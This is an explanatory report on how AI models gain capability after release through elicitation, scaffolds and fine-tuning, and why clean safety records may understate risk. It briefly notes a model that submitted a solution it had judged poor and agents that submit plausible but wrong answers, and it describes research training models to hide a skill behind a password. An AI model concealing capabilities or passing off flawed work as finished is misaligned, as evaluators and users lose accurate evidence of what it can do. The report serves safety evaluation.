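# Capability Gains After Release and What They Mean for AI Safety Records

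## Safety records and how a released model gains capability

An AI model can become more capable after its release even if nobody retrains it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a public set of puzzle games in the benchmark's official software, and 38.3% after OpenAI's staff changed how that software handled the model's memory.

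The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material instead. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied that its official scores use one standard setup, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair, as The Decoder reported. That rule is sensible for ranking models, but less helpful to someone who wants to know what the model can do in practice, because OpenAI's own products, ChatGPT and Codex, already ran with both settings switched on. ARC Prize has since tested a newer model in both kinds of setup. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% in the standard software and 98.6% in a version that preserved its reasoning.

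People who decide whether to release, buy or regulate a model rely on its safety record, which consists of its evaluation results and the incidents, or lack of incidents, observed so far during its use. If the model can do more than anyone has yet seen it do, a record without serious harm may show only that nobody has drawn out the capability needed to cause such harm.

### What a safety record contains

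The first part of the record comes from evaluations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define these as systematic assessments, before or after deployment, of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. Testers observe how the model behaves on tasks they chose, in a setup they built. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, began its examination of GPT-5.6 Sol with a suite of software tasks meant to estimate the model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, access to its raw written-out reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex software. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve what METR published.

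According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the vast majority of benchmark evaluations of model safety test the model on its own, by giving it prompts and scoring its responses. Yet many people now use models inside agents, which plan, call tools and act over many steps. Even small changes of format can move a safety score. The paper describes a model that scores 90% on a bias benchmark with multiple-choice options and 99% on the same questions without them.

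The second part of the record is the history of use, in which large numbers of people use the model for their own purposes rather than for set tasks. It includes whatever harm somebody notices, traces to an AI system and reports. The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The database's editors accept alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harms. Both collections depend on news reports.

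Stanford University's AI Index recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which cites these figures, calls such numbers severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law sets a high threshold for mandatory reports. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that growing media scrutiny accounts for part of the rise, but that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents. Developers can collect much fuller data about their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse data that companies keep internal.

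These totals combine incidents from every kind of AI system, so they are weak evidence about any one model. They also omit the number of exposures, which is needed to calculate a hazard rate, the probability of a given harm per exposure or per unit of time. An exposure is a use in which the harm could have occurred and somebody could have noticed it, so a million requests for recipes are not exposures to the risk of a cyberattack. Whether a request counts as an exposure can also depend on how skilled the user is at getting the model to perform.

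### Elicitation and related terms

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolds, computing budget or fine-tuning. People do this on a small scale when they get a muddled answer about a tax form, then paste in the form and ask the model to go through it line by line. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists more elaborate methods, such as generating many answers and picking the best, or having several copies of a model criticise one another.

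The elicitation gap is the difference between what people have observed a model do and what it could do with better elicitation. Similarly, photos taken only in a camera's automatic mode don't show what a professional could get from the same camera. Published evaluations of AI models often omit which mode the testers used. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. In their view, a statement about what a model can do that omits how it was elicited is a statement about one test configuration.

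A safety judgement needs an upper limit on what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the score a model will achieve. A low score shows only that the model can do at least that much. To treat it as an upper bound, testers must have tried hard to raise it and failed. How well such attempts work is a messy empirical question, according to the same essay. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already make such attempts, using elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of likely misusers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

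Some failures are much better evidence of a model's limits than others. METR's elicitation guidelines separate "spurious" failures, which have an easy fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. If faulty code cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds and a little further training would remove the refusal, the failure is spurious and the evaluator should correct for it. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the failure is probably real. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment. The guidelines also allow for a safety margin, added to a measured capability to cover gains that may come later.

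A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model's performance after its initial training without retraining it from scratch: better prompts, tools, scaffolds, selection among several answers, or fine-tuning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, some of these improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, at less than 1% of the cost. This multiple of training compute is the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain.

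A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in repeated steps. A language model on its own only produces text. A coding assistant can open a file, run the program, read the error message and try again because a scaffold carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. When a chatbot user picks the "think longer" option before asking for a travel plan, the same model uses more test-time compute, and the answer costs more to produce.

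Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. It does this by training the model further on a comparatively small amount of data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its own contracts so that new drafts follow the house style.

Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds its weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, so anyone can modify the model. The developer can later remove the download, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, and people can keep using and changing them.

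### Three explanations of a harmless record

Suppose a model has been in wide use for a year and nobody has traced a serious cyberattack to it. The model may lack the capability, or it may have the capability but nobody has elicited it. It may also have a capability that someone could readily elicit, with safeguards or a lack of motive preventing harm. Motive here includes the intentions of users, few of whom want to attack anything, and any dispositions the model acquired in training.

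Two of these explanations correspond to standard arguments for releasing a model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four categories. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the claim is that it could not do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, the claim is that it would not do so even though it could. The fourth category, deference to credible AI advisers, is for much more powerful systems. Undrawn capability can make an inability argument wrong, but it has no category of its own because it gives no reason to expect safety.

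Clymer and colleagues set out what an inability argument requires. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how users or the system itself could cause the harm, then designs tests of the tasks the system would have to manage for those strategies to succeed. The system must fail these tests even after fine-tuning aimed at them. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant capability, that the system will remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment, and that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues consider the last requirement hard to justify because, for example, a red team is unlikely to discover the best scaffold for any given task. A developer can reply that advances in scaffolds will be too small to matter, or that it will watch for them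 and reassess, but both replies are forecasts about what other people will invent.

The weakness matters because inability is the natural starting point for a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rest mostly on inability and move away from it as systems cross dangerous capability thresholds. Some models may have reached that point. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If those models have caused no such harm, the safeguards may be the reason, so the models' clean record is weak evidence of inability.

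An outside observer would see no incidents under any of the three explanations, but each supports a different expectation. If the model lacks a capability, it stays harmless until something adds it. If safeguards are preventing harm, they work until somebody gets around them or removes them. If the model has the capability but nobody has drawn it out, the safety lasts until somebody finds the right method, which might be a prompt that anyone can copy. The discussion from here on is about this third case.

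### Latent and added capability

A capability is latent if the model already had it at release but the means of drawing it out were missing, and added if later training put it there. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers deliberately created latent capabilities by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task when the skill was hidden with the more robust of two methods. The researchers knew the skill was there because they had hidden it, whereas someone testing an ordinary model can't be sure whether a latent skill exists. The researchers also note that people have drawn latent capabilities out of real models, sometimes long after release.

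Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether further training draws out capability a model already had or adds new capability. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert treats most of what happens after the main phase of training as elicitation. He compares it to a Formula 1 team that keeps the same chassis and engine and spends the season improving everything else. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between versions while its developers left most of the original training unchanged. Whether the capability behind that 13-point gain was already in the model or came from the new data is partly a matter of definition.

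Whether a capability was latent in a released model or added later matters little to someone who relies on the model's safety record. They want to know what the model will do next year, but the record describes a system that could do less, or that people used less well. A hospital that approved a model on last year's evidence faces the same problem whether a new scaffold or fine-tuning produced the change. The distinction does help identify who can cause a gain. Any user may stumble on a prompt that brings out a latent capability, but adding one requires access to the training process. For a closed model, that usually means going through the developer, who can test the new version before releasing it. With an open-weight model, anyone with the data and the computers can add a capability without anyone having to test the result.

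### The argument in premises

The case against taking a clean record at face value runs as follows.

1. A released model has a clean safety record: evaluators found no dangerous capability, and nobody has reported serious harm from its use.
2. A clean record suggests that the danger is low.
3. Evaluators and users produced this record with weak elicitation.
4. Elicitation improves after release.
5. So the record says less about the danger of later use than about the danger of the use that produced it.

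In the third premise, "weak" means weak compared with later elicitation. Evaluators who used every method their field knew may still have elicited weakly in this sense, if users two years later can get much more from the same weights. The fourth premise is about elicitation in general, so it can be true even if a particular technique adds nothing to a particular model. The conclusion doesn't contradict the second premise, so a clean record still counts in a model's favour. How much it counts depends on how large the later gains are and how hard people had already tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

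## How the size of a capability gain is measured

Researchers measure capability gains in percentage points on a benchmark, in multiples of training compute, in time horizon, or in the cost of reaching a fixed accuracy. The same improvement can look large in one unit and small in another. Most published figures also compare two setups at a single moment, so they don't measure how one model improves over time, which is what makes a safety record go out of date.

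### Percentage points on a benchmark

To measure a gain in percentage points, a tester runs the benchmark with and without the enhancement and subtracts the second score from the first. The result is easy to understand and check, but its significance depends on the starting score. An improvement from 45% to 55% reduces failures from 55 in every 100 tasks to 45, while an improvement from 88% to 98% reduces them from 12 to 2. A model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points.

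Training compute gives a rough idea of how much the difference matters. Scores plotted against the logarithm of training compute often form an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, fitted such a curve to the scores of eleven models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On their curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem (successes divided by failures) by about 3.2. Going from 45% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.5, which would take about 2.2 times the compute. Going from 88% to 98% multiplies them by 6.7, which would take about 43 times the compute. The estimate of 43 is very rough because GPT-4 was the only model near the top of the curve.

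Tests of dangerous capabilities can miss improvement at the bottom of the scale, where scores stay flat. A model can go from hopeless to nearly competent at a long task and still score zero because it never finishes.

Subtraction also requires a reliable starting score. Lifland and colleagues found four scores for GPT-4 on HumanEval without a scaffold, each from a different paper: 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. A scaffold called Reflexion, which has the model review its failed attempts before it tries again, raised GPT-4's score to 91%. That is a gain of 24 points over the lowest starting score or 4 points over the highest.

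### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain lets researchers compare enhancements tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's survey of post-training enhancements, which Tom Davidson and three colleagues wrote in December 2023, sets out the calculation in four steps.

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, p*.
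3. Estimate C', the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C' by C. The ratio C'/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

A gain of 5 means the enhanced model performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with five times the compute, and a gain of 1 means the enhancement did not improve performance. The method assumes that developers trained both models as efficiently as possible, so C and C' are the least compute needed to reach their level of performance.

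Step 3 is the difficult one because nobody trains a large new model just to find C'. The survey usually compares the small enhanced model with an existing larger model that lacks the enhancement. If the small model performs better, C' must be greater than the larger model's training compute, which gives a lower bound on the gain.

Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. With these tools it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions involving dates. The survey estimates that training Toolformer took 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations and training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³, about 20 times as many, so the gain on these benchmarks is above 20. On general question answering, Toolformer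 beat a different model with about 7 times its training compute, so the gain is above 7. The translation system did not significantly improve Toolformer's performance on translation, so the gain there is about 1.

When no suitable larger model exists, the survey estimates the equivalent increase in compute by fitting a line to the available data. One technique for checking mathematical solutions raised a score by 8 points, while a model with 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher. If equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of points, the technique raises the score as much as training with about 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)).

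The measured gain can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance the old method reaches with compute C. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an example from that paper, which compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer's gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. This example concerns training methods rather than enhancements to a finished model, but several enhancements in the 2023 survey also helped large models more than small ones. A figure measured on a 6.7-billion-parameter model may therefore be wrong for a much larger one.

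### The 2023 survey's measurements

The survey sorted enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the techniques it could measure had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Some left the cost of running a model unchanged, while others made it 100 times higher or more. Fine-tuning sometimes used less than 0.01% of the original training compute. The survey put the cost of GPT-4's training compute at around $50 million, so 0.01% would cost about $5,000. Because many people could afford such improvements, the survey proposed a safety buffer for models awaiting release. The table gives six of the survey's estimates.

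| Technique | What it involves | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Run-time cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Fine-tuning a model to use five tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting | Putting solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one set of language tasks, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
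| Chain-of-thought prompting | Getting the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 |
| LATS agent | Searching through many attempts and testing them | Above 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Verification | Having a second model rate 100 answers and submit the best | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Learning from a teacher model | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |

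Some figures in the table need qualification. Learning from a teacher cannot improve the most capable models, because it requires a better model to learn from. Lifland and colleagues later put the run-time cost of LATS at about 168 times the baseline, after checking with its developers. The table also describes models from 2020 to 2023. Developers now train models to reason step by step, so today's baseline models already include part of what the survey counted as an enhancement.

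Davidson and his coauthors took their results from the papers that introduced the techniques and ran no experiments themselves. People who invent a technique tend to publish results on benchmarks where it does well, and many of those benchmarks are narrow. Learning to use a calculator helps a model with arithmetic and little else, whereas five times the training compute would probably make it better at most things.

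The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting can depend heavily on which models are used to calculate it. The figure of 9 comes from PaLM, a family of Google models. A 62-billion-parameter version with the technique beat a 540-billion-parameter version without it, but the larger model was easier to beat because it had received too little training for its size. When the survey repeated the calculation with better-trained models and mostly less mathematical tasks, it got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the technique raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, but the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05 because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

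The opposite error occurs when extra training compute barely helps with a task, because any improvement then looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. For a mathematics model called Minerva, fine-tuning combined with a vote among many answers had an estimated gain of 1,200,000 on one benchmark, and the survey calls some of its Minerva estimates implausibly high. For tasks that no plain model can do at any size, such as operating laboratory equipment, C' doesn't exist and the gain is undefined. The survey gives no figure for many scaffolds for this reason, so the unit works worst for enhancements that let a model act in the world.

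The survey also could not establish what happens when people combine techniques. It predicted diminishing returns, in which case multiplying the separate gains together would overestimate the combined gain. In one of the few cases with data, the developers of the programming system AlphaCode added six techniques one after another to a one-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, although three of the six additions lowered it slightly.

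Controlled experiments would settle some of these questions and are feasible on small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well without a given improvement.

### Time horizon and cost at equal accuracy

A time horizon uses a unit that people already understand, so a model that succeeds at four-hour tasks 50% of the time is easier to picture than one that scores 61%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calculates horizons from over a hundred software tasks. Horizons have no ceiling at 100%, but in practice they can only be measured up to the length of the longest tasks in the collection. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that the collection had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. With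 so few hard tasks, the estimates depend more on the method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

Equal multiples of a time horizon can also represent unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Above and below that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An enhancement that moves a model's horizon through the 2-to-30-minute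 range will look like a larger gain than it is.

This also complicates converting between time horizon and training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that the logarithm of time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute within two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. That would allow a rough conversion of a compute-equivalent gain into hours, but Fithian's result suggests that the conversion rate is not constant. A horizon also depends on the computing budget the testers allow.

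To measure cost at equal accuracy, the tester fixes an accuracy level and measures the cost of reaching it, rather than measuring accuracy itself as a benchmark score does. This is the most useful unit for judging who could afford a capability, since fewer people can pay $10,000 per attempt for an attack than $10. It can't measure gains on tasks that were previously impossible at any price.

Eli Lifland's notes, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), cite an Epoch AI analysis in which the cost of reaching a fixed performance fell by a median factor of 40 a year. Lifland warns against reading this as a 40-fold improvement in the underlying methods. Much of the fall comes from having small models learn from larger ones, training small models for longer, and fitting models too closely to the benchmarks. Most of it also comes from new models, so it is poor evidence about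 what happens to an old one.

### Following one model and comparing setups

Researchers can retest a model as new techniques appear, keeping the weights, tasks and scoring the same. Any rise in the score is then a gain after release. They can also test the model with and without a technique on the same occasion. The difference in score is a gain after release only if users did not have the better setup at release.

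OpenAI's tripled score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games reflects a difference between setups. Users of ChatGPT and Codex gained nothing from the increase because those products already had the better setup. In a safety record, an evaluation that misses a capability in everyday use is a different problem from a model that becomes more capable a year after testing. The remedy for the first problem is to test the product as people use it.

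A comparison between an older model and a newer one is even further from measuring a gain after release. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on a set of graduate-level science questions. Its central estimate across several benchmarks and models was about 10, with roughly half coming from additional training and half from longer thinking at run time. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. These figures measure what reasoning training can add to a model like GPT-4o, but GPT-4o users had to switch to o1 to get that gain.

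Lifland and colleagues collected data that come close to tracking one model over time. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the HumanEval problems. By October, other researchers had reported 68.1% with the Reflexion scaffold and 86.9% with LATS. The total rise of almost 39 points in seven months used about 168 times the run-time compute and put GPT-3.5 above the newer GPT-4's average unaided score of 79%. However, different teams ran the tests, and the spread in GPT-4's baseline scores shows how much that alone can affect results. Some of the rise may come from differences in prompts or model version.

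### An attempt to forecast the gains

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos published a forecast of how capable a model released in one year would become with the enhancements of later years, as part of risk assessment work for the organisation SaferAI. Hardly anyone had followed a single model over time, so they tried to reconstruct the trend from comparisons of setups.

They listed enhancements by date, from few-shot prompting in May 2020 to LATS in October 2023, and guessed what each would be worth on an average task. They then guessed how well each technique combined with earlier ones of the same type. For example, they gave chain-of-thought prompting a gain of 3 but counted only half of it on a logarithmic scale. This multiplied the running total for prompting by the square root of 3, raising it from 26 to 45.

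To combine the five types, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and gave each one less weight than the one before:

Total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

C₀ is the largest total, and M ranges from 0, where only the largest gain counts, to 1, where the gains multiply in full. The group chose 0.6, largely by judgement. Their final totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000, compared with about 860 million if the totals were multiplied in full.

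The resulting trend was a tenfold gain each year, but it ranged from 4-fold to 40-fold for values of M from 0.3 to 0.8, all of which the group thought defensible. Growth in run-time compute over the period inflates the estimate, while the list probably missed many enhancements, which lowers it. The group expected these errors to roughly cancel. It also expected diminishing returns for any one model, since no enhancement was likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

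Lifland and colleagues concluded that the existing data were insufficient and recommended running experiments on a fixed model and forecasting raw performance instead of compute-equivalent gain. In notes a year later, Lifland advised taking the tenfold figure "very lightly". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a lower figure, Anthropic's informal estimate that enhancements improve efficiency threefold a year. Neither figure is reliable enough to predict how much a particular model will improve after release. If even the lower rate held for a single model, its efficiency would increase ninefold in two years.

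### Benchmark gains and practical gains

A model can also gain more on a benchmark than it does in practice. In March 2026, METR published a study of this using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The benchmark counts an issue as solved if the model's code passes automated tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 code changes written by AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

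Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

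A benchmark gain can consist largely of work that maintainers would reject. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many more solutions passed the tests, but the share that maintainers would accept hardly rose, because most of the additional solutions had quality problems. Over the whole period, the acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. METR considers this trend weak evidence because it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best at the time of their release.

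Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the faults. If so, the benchmark overstates what people got from these models at the time, but may be a reasonable guide to what they could get later.

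Judgement is harder to test automatically, and more recent models still have trouble with it. In November 2026, METR published capability measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tests included designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

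How much a safety assessment should discount a benchmark gain depends on the harm. Code that breaks into a server works whether or not a maintainer would approve of its style, so automated tests may be a fair measure of that danger. A long scientific project requires good judgement at many points that can't be checked automatically, so a higher benchmark score is weaker evidence that the danger from such projects has grown.

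## Prompts, tools and agent scaffolds

Better prompts, tools and scaffolds don't change a model's weights, so anyone who can send text to a model can try them. Many scaffolds are free to download, and they change quickly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a count of more than two releases a day for popular coding scaffolds. If newer scaffolds made the same model much more capable, safety tests would go out of date very fast. In some published comparisons, a different scaffold nearly doubles a model's score, while in others any difference could be due to chance.

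Prompt wording alone now matters little on tests that need a single answer. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the same 198 science questions with different prompts and sampling settings. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of one setup varied about as much. Prompts matter more on tasks with many steps, where they usually come as part of a scaffold.

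### The agent loop

The simplest scaffold that turns a text model into an agent is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Suppose the treasurer of a choir gives an agent a folder of accounts and asks how much the choir spent on sheet music last year. The work might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model some general instructions, a description of the available tools and the treasurer's question. The model writes a sentence of reasoning, that it needs to know which files exist, and a command that lists them.
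2. The scaffold runs the command, adds the list of files to the text and sends everything back. The model writes a command to display the first lines of a file called "expenses".
3. The scaffold runs that too. The file has columns for date, category and amount, so the model writes a short program that adds up the amounts in the category "sheet music".
4. The program crashes because somebody typed a pound sign into one of the amounts. The scaffold returns the error message, and the model writes a corrected program, which prints a total of £412.
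5. The model writes one more command, to list all the categories, and finds a few purchases under "scores". It adds them, gets £468 and calls the tool that submits an answer, which ends the loop.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send the whole history each time. Token use therefore grows with roughly the square of the number of calls, as Epoch AI notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A task with twice as many steps can use about four times as many tokens.

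Everything in this loop is a design choice. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compares the source code of coding agents along 12 dimensions and argues that each choice affects what the model sees, what it can do, and whether its errors spread or get corrected. One such choice is whether the user or the model controls the loop. For example, if the treasurer opens the right file first, the agent doesn't have to find it.

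### Planning, proposals, rating and memory

More elaborate scaffolds add calls to the model before, after or alongside each action. The simplest addition is a plan. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a planner-then-executor design, in which the model first writes a plan without any tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. In a second design, planner-actor-rater, the model plays three roles. The planner splits the task into parts, the actor does the work, and the rater reviews progress and either asks for a revision or declares the task finished. For the choir's accounts, a plan might include checking for other category names before the model has a plausible total and a reason to stop.

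A scaffold can also have the model propose several actions and pick one. In Triframe, a scaffold that METR uses, the model suggests a strategy before every action, proposes actions in several parallel calls, and then compares the proposals in several more. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated proposal. This helps when a good action is easier to recognise than to think of, or when a bad one is hard to undo. For example, one proposal might be to delete the pound signs from the choir's original accounts, and another to make the program ignore them. The model can reject the first when it compares them, before anyone loses data.

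Memory matters when the history no longer fits in the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. A scaffold can drop the oldest messages, replace them with a summary, or let the model save notes to a file. Changes of this kind produced the improvement on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games described earlier. Liu and Han also cite an experiment by Sydney Lewis in which managing the history better nearly doubled a small model's score when the window held only 20,000 tokens.

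Small improvements to each step can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of its attempts. If a rater catches enough mistakes to raise that to 98%, the model will finish 67%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

### How scaffolds fail

A scaffold can also make a model perform worse, often because of a small technical detail. Liu and Han ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in three scaffolds on 445 software issues, and it scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. The likely cause was a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, prompted the model to continue when a response hit the limit, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them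 failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, although the improvement was not statistically significant.

Agents also often fail by running out of context. The minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent cannot shorten its history, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at the hardest issues overflowed the context window. Most of those attempts were on issues that the model also failed in the other scaffolds, so the overflow probably prevented few successes.

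A model can score poorly because it does not know how to use the tools it is given. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that some models often could not call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold at all, and these attempts counted as failures. A tester who looked only at the score would have underestimated the models' programming ability.

Features that help an agent work with a person can be useless or get in the way in an automated test. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are mostly used by people who check in on the work. In one of METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

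Scaffolds also differ in how they fail when a task is too hard. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands more often submitted plausible but wrong solutions or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The pattern was similar for both models. These differences affect how much supervision an agent needs, because a person can see at once that an agent has stopped but has to check a wrong answer to find the error.

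### Evidence for large gains

Differences tend to be largest when the comparison is with a deliberately simple scaffold. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and it solved about 33% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The best scaffold on the public leaderboard known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

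Pimpale and colleagues explain that top scaffolds usually give the model more tools or computation, and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. A scaffold built for fixing bugs in Python projects may do little for other work. But someone could also build a scaffold for a particular harmful task, so specialised gains still matter for safety.

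The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks this gap across successive models by comparing the strongest model in a basic ReAct scaffold with the strongest agent that outside developers had built by the same date. On SWE-bench, the outside scaffolds were furthest ahead in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It is unclear from the report whether this is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. Historically, even the newest model in a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. In AISI's most recent tests, the gap shows signs of narrowing. This could be a real trend, or it could be because scores are near the benchmark's maximum or because scaffold developers have not yet caught up with the newest models.

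A gain can also appear within days of a published result. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The following week, Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did much better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the team checked and got 78% with that scaffold. The team also corrected grading errors and removed one impossible task, which raised the score to 95%, so only the first 36 points of the increase came from the scaffold. Anyone relying on the original 42% would have badly underestimated a model that was already public.

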